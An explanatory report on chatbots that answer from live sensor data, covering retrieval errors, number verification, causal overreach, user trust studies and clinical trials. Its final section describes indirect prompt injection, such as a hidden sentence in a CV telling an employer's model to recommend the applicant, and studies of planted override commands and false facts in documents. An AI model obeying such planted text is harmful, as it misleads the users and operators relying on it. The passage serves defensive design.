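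Models can also miss contradictions within the data. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a location record placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which would require a speed of 42 km/h. None of the models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, flagged the contradiction, and some answered that the person was probably "in transit".

Telling the model to be sceptical of retrieved data can also make it reject good data. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) recorded each model's answers to 542 factual questions from memory, then supplied tool results known to be right or wrong. Four small open models kept a correct answer against a wrong tool result in only 6.5–17.1% of cases, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 21%. When their own answer was wrong, the small models used a correct tool result in 86.0–93.1% of cases.

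The researchers then tried prompts that encouraged doubt. A prompt asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge which source was more likely to be correct made it keep right answers 32 points more often, but it also used correct tool results 9 points less often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Consider only disagreements in which exactly one source is right, and let w be the share in which it is the model's memory. The prompt changes accuracy by

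$$32w - 9(1-w)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if w is above 22%. A milder warning that the tool might be unreliable gained 13 points and lost 7, so w would have to exceed 35%.

For live readings, w is close to zero, so encouraging the model to choose between the two sources would do more harm than good. When the tool returned an error, the prompt to compare sources also lowered the model's abstention rate by 54 points, and the warning lowered it by 61.

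Training can cause the same problem. After one form of training, Mistral 7B kept correct answers 42 points more often but used correct tool results 28 points less often. Two other models improved without a detectable loss of this kind, so the trade-off is not inevitable, but developers need to measure both effects.

A simpler approach is to use the software checks described in the previous section to decide whether data are credible. The model then reports the value and points out anything unusual. It could write, for example, "The station reported 400 µg/m³ at 08:00, far above its usual range, and the service has marked the reading as provisional." When Varlamov and colleagues asked people to choose between possible responses, people generally preferred ones that mentioned a disagreement. But the small models never mentioned a disagreement in 120 answers with a wrong tool result, so a developer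 shouldn't expect such a comment unless the software supplies it.

Larger models may notice more errors, but they also raise false alarms. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that six models treated a well-formed but wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, and also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

### Finding the right row in a long table

Even a model that relies entirely on its context has to find the right value in it. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses the term *data referencing errors* for values that a model miscopies from a table or leaves out. It separates these from calculation errors. This distinction is sensible because a model can add correctly and still give the wrong total if it took one number from the wrong row.

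Readings from one station look alike, so each extra row gives the model another value it could mistake for the right one. A year of hourly readings from one station has 8,760 rows, or about 175,000 tokens at 20 tokens per row.

Models generally do worse with longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, first with 32,000 tokens of text and then with 128,000. The median drop in accuracy was 10.4 points, and all but one model got worse. Most models also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3% to 12%.

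*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models with inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' scores declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, but some then dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. A developer who tests a chatbot with a month of readings therefore can't assume it will handle a year of them.

Much shorter inputs can cause problems too. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev, a model that chooses from fixed options, was 93.5% accurate with inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% accurate with about 20,000. Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 all made the least use of evidence near the middle of the input, a weakness researchers had already found in older models. In a long table, a model might therefore be more likely to overlook a reading from the middle of the month than the first or last one.

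Task difficulty matters as well as length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some of the simpler tasks even with 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. This may help explain why DataGemma quoted statistics so faithfully from long tables, since copying a labelled number is much easier than, say, finding every hour in which one station's reading exceeded another's.

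None of these tests used GPT-6.2 Astra, and most used ordinary documents or artificial tasks rather than sensor tables, so the exact figures may not apply to a current chatbot. But a developer can avoid most of the risk by sending fewer rows. If the parent in Eastbrook wants the eight o'clock reading, the software can send that one record instead of the whole day's. Even a short addition can lower accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding four related documents to the correct one lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 94% to 84%.

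### Calculations, units and rounding

Many questions need a number that isn't in any row, such as an average or a change since last week. A language model that works it out in text predicts the digits as it does words, so a long calculation gives it many chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each addition right 99.9% of the time, and whose mistakes never cancel out, would total a week's 168 hourly readings correctly about 85% of the time, and a year's readings almost never. A database can calculate either total exactly in a fraction of a second.

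*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) compared models' answers to the same questions with and without tools. Arithmetic was among the tasks where the answers differed most often. Across all tasks, GPT-4o's two answers differed 14.1% of the time. Only the answer with tools was right in 7.2% of all cases, and only the answer without them in 2.7%.

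A model may not use a correct result even when it is given one. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers to maths problems for which models had tools. In 40–60% of these, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model went with its own reasoning. The reverse happened with short factual questions. Models may be less likely to abandon a result they have just worked out than a fact they have only recalled. It's therefore worth checking that the tool's number appears in the answer.

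Software should also handle unit conversion. A reading of 0.06 looks low next to a limit of 35 µg/m³, but if the record is in milligrams per cubic metre, the reading equals 60 µg/m³. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) show that familiar associations can lead a model to ignore information in the question. For example, many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 questions designed with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. A model that usually sees particle readings in micrograms could overlook a different unit in the same way.

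Some conversions also depend on whether the number is a level or a change. A temperature of 2 °C is 35.6 °F, but a rise of 2 °C is a rise of 3.6 °F. The software must determine which kind of value it has before it can choose the formula.

The software should round a reading only after comparing it with the limit, so that it correctly reports 35.4 µg/m³ as above the limit of 35. The answer should also show enough digits to make sense to the user, since "35, which is above the limit of 35" would look like a mistake.

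### Computed summaries and the water-tank study

Software can do these calculations in advance and give the model a short summary instead of the raw series. For a hypothetical household with a water tank, a week of hourly measurements could become a few lines: average use of 310 litres a day, 12% more than last month; lowest use of 6 litres an hour, around 03:00; and data for 165 of 168 hours. The model then doesn't have to add up the measurements or find patterns in them.

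The summary should include the night-time minimum, because the average alone would not show that water flows at three in the morning, which could mean a leak. The model can't recover figures that the summary leaves out, so a chatbot should also be able to query the original readings when a user asks about something the summary doesn't cover.

Rico and Larson (2026), of the MIT Media Lab, tested a prompt of this kind in *Making Sense of Sensors*, using data representing a year of water consumption from household storage tanks. The prompt combined statistical summaries with details of the sensors and information about how households use water. With this structured information, the models' answers were clearer and closer to the data, with fewer hallucinations, fewer contradictions of the data, and less misuse of the background information.

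The measurements in this study were synthetic, however, so they may lack the gaps and odd faults of readings from real tanks. Three language models scored the answers against written criteria. Such evaluators are quick and consistent, but they can share the weaknesses of the models they score. Sun and colleagues found that conflicts between memory and context also distort the judgments of language-model evaluators, so an evaluator might mark down an answer that correctly reports an unusual reading.

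On the related project page, *AxolRAG*, Rico compares an ordinary language model, a model with additional training, and the trained model with retrieved background information. The trained model with retrieval did best, with a task success rate of 96.6% on synthetic data and 91.1% on data from real sensors. Its failure rate was therefore more than two and a half times as high on real data (8.9%) as on synthetic data (3.4%).

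Neither experiment isolates the effect of computed summaries, because the prompts also contained other information. They are worth using regardless of these scores, because a correctly programmed average is right every time and doesn't need the checking that a model's own average does.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

A developer can also check each number after the model has written it. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a method for doing this that he developed at the World Bank. The example is economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, and it works as follows:

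1. The data service returns a *claim record*, which gives the value an identifier and states what it measures.

```json
{
  "claim_id": "clm_7ef6",
  "indicator": "GDP growth",
  "entity": "Philippines",
  "time": "2024",
  "value": 5.7,
  "unit": "%",
  "metadata": {"dataset": "World Development Indicators"}
}
```

2. The model writes its answer and puts a tag around each number that it takes from a record, such as `<claim id="clm_7ef6">6</claim>%`.
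3. A *matching policy* states how closely the number has to agree with the record. The data provider or the developer can set it.
4. Ordinary software, the *verifier*, looks up the identifier and compares the two values under that policy.
5. The chatbot's interface displays the result. A matching number gets a tick, a tagged number that fails gets a warning, and an untagged number gets no mark.

Let v\* be the value in the record and v the number in the answer, converted to the same unit. The main matching rules are

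$$\text{exact:}\quad v = v^*$$

$$\text{rounded to } d \text{ decimals:}\quad \mathrm{round}_d(v) = \mathrm{round}_d(v^*)$$

$$\text{tolerance:}\quad |v - v^*| \le \max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$$

The tolerance rule uses the larger of two margins, a fixed margin δ and a margin ρ proportional to the value. The answer must also include a word such as "about". Another rule treats different ways of writing a large number as equal, so "41 thousand" matches 41,000.

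If the model reports growth of 5.7% as 6%, the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Number in the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6% | Warning |
| Rounded to one decimal | 6% | Warning, because 6.0 is not 5.7 |
| Rounded to a whole number | 6% | Verified |
| Tolerance of 0.5 points | "about 6%" | Verified |
| Tolerance of 0.5 points | 6%, without "about" | Warning |
| Any rule, but no tag | 6% | No mark |

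No rule suits every use. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses, one decimal for growth figures, and a tolerance for journalism.

The rounding rule can accept wrong answers because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, an answer of 6.4% would also pass against a recorded value of 5.7%, since both round to 6. A stricter rule would round only the recorded value and require the answer to equal the result, which would accept 6% and reject 6.4%.

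Exact matching can be too strict. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned a growth rate of 5.69201612823412%, and the model sensibly rounded it to 5.69%, but the exact-match rule still produced a warning. If warnings often appear next to good answers, users may start to ignore them.

### What a verified number guarantees

The method's *soundness theorem* guarantees that any number the software marks as verified matches at least one retrieved record under the policy. The proof is short, because the verifier gives the mark only after finding a match. The interface produces the mark, so the model can't fake one by writing a tick or the word "verified".

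This guarantees only that one number matches its source, so the clogged sensor's reading of 8 µg/m³ would still pass. If the olanzapine record wrongly contained 300 mg, exact matching would verify 300 mg and produce a warning for the correct dose of 30 mg. When the model's memory conflicts with the retrieved data, the verifier always accepts the data, so the quality checks have to come earlier. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since the provider signed it, but not that the original value was correct.

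The sentence around a verified number can also be false. "Growth slumped to 5.7%" would get a tick even if growth had risen. In the demonstration, the model described the 5.69% as "projected", although nothing in the retrieved record identifies it as a projection. A rule that allowed two decimals would have verified the number and left "projected" in place.

A number may come from the wrong record. Suppose the model writes that pollution at 08:00 was 34 µg/m³ but tags the 34 with the identifier of the 07:00 reading. The number passes the check because it matches the tagged record. The interface can show the record's details when a user points at the mark, but only users who do this would see the mistake. Automatically printing the station and time next to the number would be safer.

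The basic method also covers only values that appear in a record, not averages or ratios that the model derives from them. Solatorio proposes extending it to these by verifying calculations on the original values. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) uses a related approach to evaluate generated statements about tables, turning each statement into a small Python program and running it on the source table. This can test a claim such as "most hours were below the limit", but the program must match the sentence's meaning.

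Numbers without tags remain unverified, so the method's usefulness depends on how reliably the model adds tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments with "reasonable recall" but gives no measured tagging rate, and neither does the World Bank's article about the method. If a model tagged 90% of its numbers and each omission was independent, an answer with nine numbers would have only a 39% chance of being fully tagged. Nine is about the average for the DataGemma answers that used retrieved tables. Most such answers would then contain at least one untagged number, which could still be correct.

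A developer can avoid copying errors by having the model write only the record's identifier, which the software replaces with the value. This prevents the model from accidentally turning 5.7 into 6, but it could still choose the wrong identifier or write the number itself.

### Verification and citations

Citations, which show where a number is supposed to have come from, are a more common safeguard. A chatbot might link the growth figure to the World Bank's database so that the user can check it, but the link looks the same if the chatbot writes 6.7% instead of 5.7%. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* makes this the main argument for its method, in which the verifier tests whether the number matches the retrieved value.

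The article also points out that high average accuracy is of little use to someone who needs to know whether one particular figure is right. A mark next to that figure is more useful, provided the user understands it. A missing mark is easy to overlook, and people may take a tick to mean that the whole sentence is true. Solatorio leaves the question of how users respond to the marks to future research.

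Citations are still useful for what the verifier can't check. A reader can open the source to see how the agency defines growth, whether the figure is provisional, and whether the sentence around it is fair. The best arrangement is to use both the verifier and citations, with each citation linking to the exact record instead of the database's front page.

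## Moving from readings to explanations and advice

On the June morning from the earlier examples, a user with asthma walks past Eastbrook Park at eight o'clock and starts wheezing. At half past nine they ask a chatbot whether the air caused the wheezing and whether they should still go for a run at noon. The chatbot fetches the right reading, 62 µg/m³, and copies it correctly. It can use that number to make four kinds of statement, three of which need evidence beyond the reading.

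| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "The station measured 62 µg/m³ from 08:00 to 09:00." | A sound record with a unit, place and time |
| Comparison | "That is above the limit." | A limit for the same averaging period and for people with asthma |
| Cause | "The pollution set off your wheezing." | The user's own exposure, other possible triggers, and what happened on other days |
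| Recommendation | "Don't run at noon." | A forecast for noon, guidance for people with asthma, and the user's present condition |

Even comparing a reading with an official limit can go wrong. Many limits for fine particles apply to a 24-hour average, not an hourly reading, and a limit meant for healthy adults may be too high for this user.

The cause of the wheezing is much harder to establish. Suppose the user keeps a diary showing wheezing on 30% of polluted mornings and 20% of clean ones. If the two groups of mornings were otherwise alike, pollution would account for about a third of the wheezing on polluted mornings, since 10 of every 30 cases wouldn't have happened in clean air. The chatbot still couldn't tell whether today's wheezing was one of those 10. Without the diary, it has only one reading and one symptom that occurred at about the same time.

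A chatbot can sometimes give advice without knowing what caused a reading, but it does need information about the future. By noon the concentration at Eastbrook Park had fallen to 9 µg/m³, so "don't run, the air is bad" would have been wrong about the air, and the wheezing is a better reason to skip the run.

Advice also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the air will be harmful, m the cost of running in harmful air, and n the cost of missing a run for nothing. Advising against the run makes sense when

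$$p > \frac{n}{n+m}$$

If running in harmful air is four times as bad as missing a run, skipping the run is the better choice when the chance of harmful air is above 20%. That threshold falls to 5% if running in harmful air is 19 times as bad, as it might be for someone with severe asthma. The same forecast can therefore justify different advice to two people, and an air sensor can't measure how bad each outcome would be for them.

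### Measuring epistemic overreach

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines *epistemic overreach* as an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify. A chatbot that states without evidence that pollution caused the wheezing has overreached, even if pollution did cause it.

The researchers used three datasets, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, in which phones and other sensors had tracked US college students. They chose 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. This is a loose definition of an unusual day, because about one day in six would qualify if the measurements followed a bell curve. Some of the drops may therefore have had no particular cause.

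Three small models explained each day: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano. Each model saw three levels of evidence, covering the day itself and the two days before it:

- "Core" evidence was activity, sleep and mood, where available.
- "Interaction" evidence added signals such as phone use, calls and conversations.
- "Context" evidence added location and the academic calendar or, in StudentLife, the student's own classes and deadlines.

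The researchers used two prompts at every level. In the "open" prompt, they asked what might have contributed to the unusual day. In the "bounded" prompt, they told the model to use only the listed evidence, treat missing values as missing, separate observations from interpretations, and hedge when the evidence was weak. Three models, three levels and two prompts give 18 explanations per day, or 14,922 in total. The open prompt also contained milder reminders on most of these points, so a chatbot with no such instructions might do worse than the open results suggest.

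Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. Three were about unsupported causes, three about missing context, three about excessive confidence, four about timing and three about unsupported diagnoses or psychological states. The overreach score is the share answered "yes":

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} x_k$$

Here x_k is 1 if the explanation overreaches in the way question k describes, and 0 otherwise. An explanation with four kinds of overreach scores 0.25.

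### More data and stricter prompts

With the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 in StudentLife, 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience, or between two and three kinds of overreach per explanation. The bounded prompt lowered these averages to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090. Each cell below gives the open-prompt average first, then the bounded-prompt average.

| Model | Evidence | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
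|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Core | 0.123 → 0.059 | 0.123 → 0.063 | 0.131 → 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | + interaction | 0.117 → 0.072 | 0.023 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.084 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | + context | 0.123 → 0.067 | 0.016 → 0.025 | 0.016 → 0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Core | 0.175 → 0.156 | 0.177 → 0.148 | 0.169 → 0.132 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | + interaction | 0.175 → 0.149 | 0.143 → 0.128 | 0.151 → 0.160 |
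| Qwen-2.5-7B | + context | 0.159 → 0.139 | 0.144 → 0.106 | 0.090 → 0.093 |
| GPT-5-nano | Core | 0.211 → 0.070 | 0.193 → 0.064 | 0.194 → 0.074 |
| GPT-5-nano | + interaction | 0.208 → 0.082 | 0.213 → 0.087 | 0.207 → 0.082 |
| GPT-5-nano | + context | 0.223 → 0.088 | 0.215 → 0.089 | 0.200 → 0.089 |

More evidence did not reliably reduce overreach. GPT-5-nano scored slightly worse with the most evidence than with the least, in all three datasets and with both prompts. With the open prompt, the average overreach score across models hardly changed in StudentLife. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM, but Llama accounted for most of that drop. A very small model that receives a much longer record may explain less, which lowers its overreach score without making the answer more useful.

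Zhu and colleagues think the risk is highest when the data are detailed enough to suggest an explanation but can't establish it. If a student has a deadline the day after a bad night, stress sounds like a convincing explanation for the poor sleep, even if the student had finished the work a week earlier.

The bounded prompt worked best on GPT-5-nano, whose scores fell by about 60% in every dataset. Qwen's fell by only 6–18%. Llama's fell by 23–46% overall but rose in three cells where they were already very low.

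The models' most common problem was claiming causes without support. With the open prompt, Claude answered "yes" to 30–39% of the questions about causes, 23–26% of those about confidence and 17–22% of those about diagnoses. The models rarely ignored missing data and almost never confused the order of events.

The scoring is strict. The prompt calls for factors that may have contributed to the day, but an answer can lose points for suggesting one, even with a "may". A doctor who listed possible causes to investigate could lose points too. I would not treat every such suggestion as equally harmful.

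 A list of possibilities that the answer clearly labels as untested could help a user, whereas a single confident story could mislead them.

To check the method, two of the researchers independently scored 100 randomly chosen explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and 86.3% of the time on the individual questions. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's overall benefit in any dataset. Random disagreements of this size largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias in the judge would not. The check shows that people can apply the questions fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure Claude's accuracy, because the researchers compared their scores only with each other's.

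The results may not carry over to the strongest models. GPT-5-nano's large improvement suggests that a more capable model might follow the bounded prompt even better. But the smallest model overreached least, and a model that writes better can produce a more persuasive story from the same data. Developers need to test this on current models because such explanations are now a consumer product. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), eligible US users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot.

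### Correct numbers, unsupported causes

One StudentLife record showed almost no activity and 13.86 hours of sleep. With the bounded prompt, Llama described both correctly and wrote that it couldn't determine the reason conclusively, but still suggested explanations involving the student's condition. The response scored 0.312.

A number checker such as Proof-Carrying Numbers can't catch this error, because the record has no field for "exhausted" or "unwell". DataGemma had the same weakness. Its statistics were accurate, but it drew about one faulty conclusion per answer.

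A GLOBEM record listed 25.67 hours of sleep for one day and flagged the day as one of poor sleep. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual for the student and suggested possible explanations. A day has only 24 hours, so the most likely explanation is an error in the data or in how software processed them. None of the 16 questions covers impossible readings, so a model could accept this one and still get a perfect score. Software has to reject such values before anyone asks what caused them.

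### What people do with displayed evidence

Zhu and colleagues measured only the text of the explanations, not how users responded. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on users and separates three responses that studies often mix up: *skepticism* (recognising that an answer may be wrong), *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still follow it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly.

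Most users don't check references often. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. User satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

Citations can also increase trust without justifying it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

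Checking a chatbot's answers doesn't stop people from relying on it either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still relied on the chatbot indirectly, such as by using it to confirm what other sources said. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm tone, specifically when it was wrong.

The way an interface presents evidence makes a difference. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence inside the interface, such as a dropdown, while other studies found that they often ignored links to outside pages. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a panel that shows the steps behind a figure, such as which website visitors the software counted. In each of two experiments, 90 people rated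 ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw the panel, another saw program code, and the third saw no evidence. The second experiment included four false statements:

| Evidence shown | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel with the steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

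Without evidence, people rated the false statements as slightly more accurate than the true ones. The panel, which also marked each false claim and the conflicting data in red, seems to have solved this problem. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a correct warning. A real chatbot would have to detect the error before it could give one. Law and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, not decisions.

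In Blanchard and colleagues' review, general warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. For a health chatbot, "this app can't tell why you slept badly" would probably be more useful than "AI can make mistakes". Explanations without sources can also increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to the review. Unsupported causes are therefore a particular concern, because they may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

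### Whether decisions improve

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw a response from CORA, a retrieval system, and its sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's response and could then change their own answer.

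Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Their ratings of the sources went along with both kinds of change:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong: switched to the right answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| CORA was wrong and the physician was right: kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

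The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also didn't control which sources seemed supportive, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. The study had no group without citations, and some of the overall improvement may have come from looking at the question a second time.

Still, these physicians had to read and rate every source, so failing to look can't explain their mistakes. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Similarly, the reading of 62 µg/m³ is accurate and relevant, but it doesn't prove that pollution caused the wheezing.

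Members of the public did less well in a larger experiment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the scenarios directly, three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. A control group, free to use whatever they normally would, did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing an action.

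Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts examined, the user's first message left out important information. Users also failed to adopt some of the models' correct suggestions. Live data could fill some of these gaps, since software can fetch a blood result that a patient has forgotten, but someone would still have to mention the symptoms. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

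*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a live-data system. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care. The model read each patient's record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. Experts judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better when officers had the model than when they did not.

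Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

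Clinical officers also often departed from the model's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The officers seem to have neglected a good deal of sound advice, unlike Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who sometimes trusted bad advice too much.

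Other trials also have mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no detectable change in physicians' decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises earlier trials in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, but did improve scores on patient-care tasks, which took longer. All of these trials involved medical decisions, so the effects may be quite different in size for someone using a chatbot to prepare for a storm or plan a run.

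### Separating observations from inferences

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an interface should separate what the data show, what is missing, what the data weakly suggest, and what nobody can conclude from them. For the user in Eastbrook, the answer could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed | Eastbrook Park measured 62 µg/m³ of fine particles from 08:00 to 09:00. You report wheezing since your walk. |
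| Weakly suggested | The guidance lists particles as a possible trigger for asthma, and the timing fits. |
| Missing | There is no pollen count, no forecast for noon and no information about your medication. |
| Unknown | These data can't show what caused your wheezing. |
| Advice | Follow your asthma plan, and don't run while you are wheezing. |

The advice is useful even though the cause remains unknown. Ordinary software can fill in the readings and list the missing data, because it has a record of which calls succeeded. Missing data is then less likely to go unreported than if the model wrote the whole answer. A second check could look for phrases such as "because of" or "led to" and block any causal claim that lacks a source for the cause itself. The researchers proposed this separation but didn't test it with users, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

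*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes another format, called "Evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. This could suit a healthy runner choosing between the park and the gym, but it is less suitable for someone who is struggling to breathe and needs one clear instruction.

Designers can also make users think before they accept advice. *VArify* (2026) discusses *cognitive forcing functions*, which might delay an answer, ask users for their own judgment first, or prompt them to consider alternatives. But users who make their own judgment first can still be misled. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, yet they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

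### When to abstain or involve a person

A chatbot doesn't have to choose between a full answer and none. It can give the reading and decline to name a cause, or give general guidance and decline to tailor it. A developer could set rules like these:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The reading is missing or unreliable | Explain this, and give no advice that depends on it |
| The reading is sound but nothing establishes a cause | Give the reading and state that the cause is unknown |
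| No approved guidance covers this user | Give the reading without a limit recalled from training, and suggest whom to ask |
| The decision needs an examination or a change of medication | Refer the user to a clinician, with the readings and their times |
| The symptoms could be an emergency | Give the emergency instruction immediately, without waiting for data |

Emergency advice should not depend on a model's wording or memory. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK. Software can instead store a list of danger signs that clinicians have approved and insert the correct local number.

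For less urgent cases, the chatbot should pass on the observations separately from its own suggestions. For example, it could send a nurse "62 µg/m³ at 08:00, wheezing since about then, medication unknown", which leaves open other causes such as pollen, an infection or a missed dose. The nurse may not look for these if the message says "wheezing caused by pollution".

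## Guarding against planted data and hidden instructions

The faulty readings described so far were accidents, but some people have a reason to falsify readings. On 15 April 2026, the official thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden jump in temperature. An anonymous trader had bet $119 on the website Polymarket that the city would pass about 18 °C that day, and made $21,398 in profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that it was one of two unexpected spikes that month on which Polymarket users won money. Police were still investigating in late April.

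A chatbot that fetched the temperature during the spike would have repeated the official figure correctly. Someone can change what a chatbot reports from live data just by changing the source, without having to influence the model's training, as they would to change what it recalls from its weights. Retrieval therefore shifts trust from the model to everyone who can alter that source, including people who can physically reach the sensor.

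### False facts and hidden commands

Someone who can write to a source can plant a false value or document, which the chatbot then reports as fact. They can also plant text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the employer's model to recommend them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between data that a model may mistake for a command and data that can distort its judgment without containing one. The second problem arises because the model has to read the data to do its job.

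Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Language models receive instructions and data together as one stream of text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He thinks developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely.

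Models can resist hidden commands and still repeat false facts. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models write industrial reports from invented documents, including sensor logs and technicians' notes. They planted text in the documents or at the end of the prompt. A Claude Sonnet model never followed planted commands to override its task, but it put false facts in its report in 45% of the trials that planted them. GPT-4o, an older model, followed 30% of the override commands and put every planted false fact in its reports.

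Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like ordinary work. Their planted text told the model that a value was wrong and needed changing, so these percentages don't measure how models respond to a record that simply contains a false number. Half the trials put the text in the prompt, where a model has more reason to follow it. Across all models and types of attack, 73% of those trials succeeded, compared with 57% of the trials that put the text in the documents.

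### What each field can carry

A strict format leaves little room for a hidden command. An air-quality record might contain these fields:

| Field | Permitted content | Could hold a command? |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | No |
| Unit | One of three listed units | No |
| Time of measurement | A date and time | No |
| Station name | Any text | Yes |
| Operator's comment | Any text | Yes |

Any of these fields could still be false. Web pages are riskier because they are mostly free text, some of which may be invisible to a human reader.

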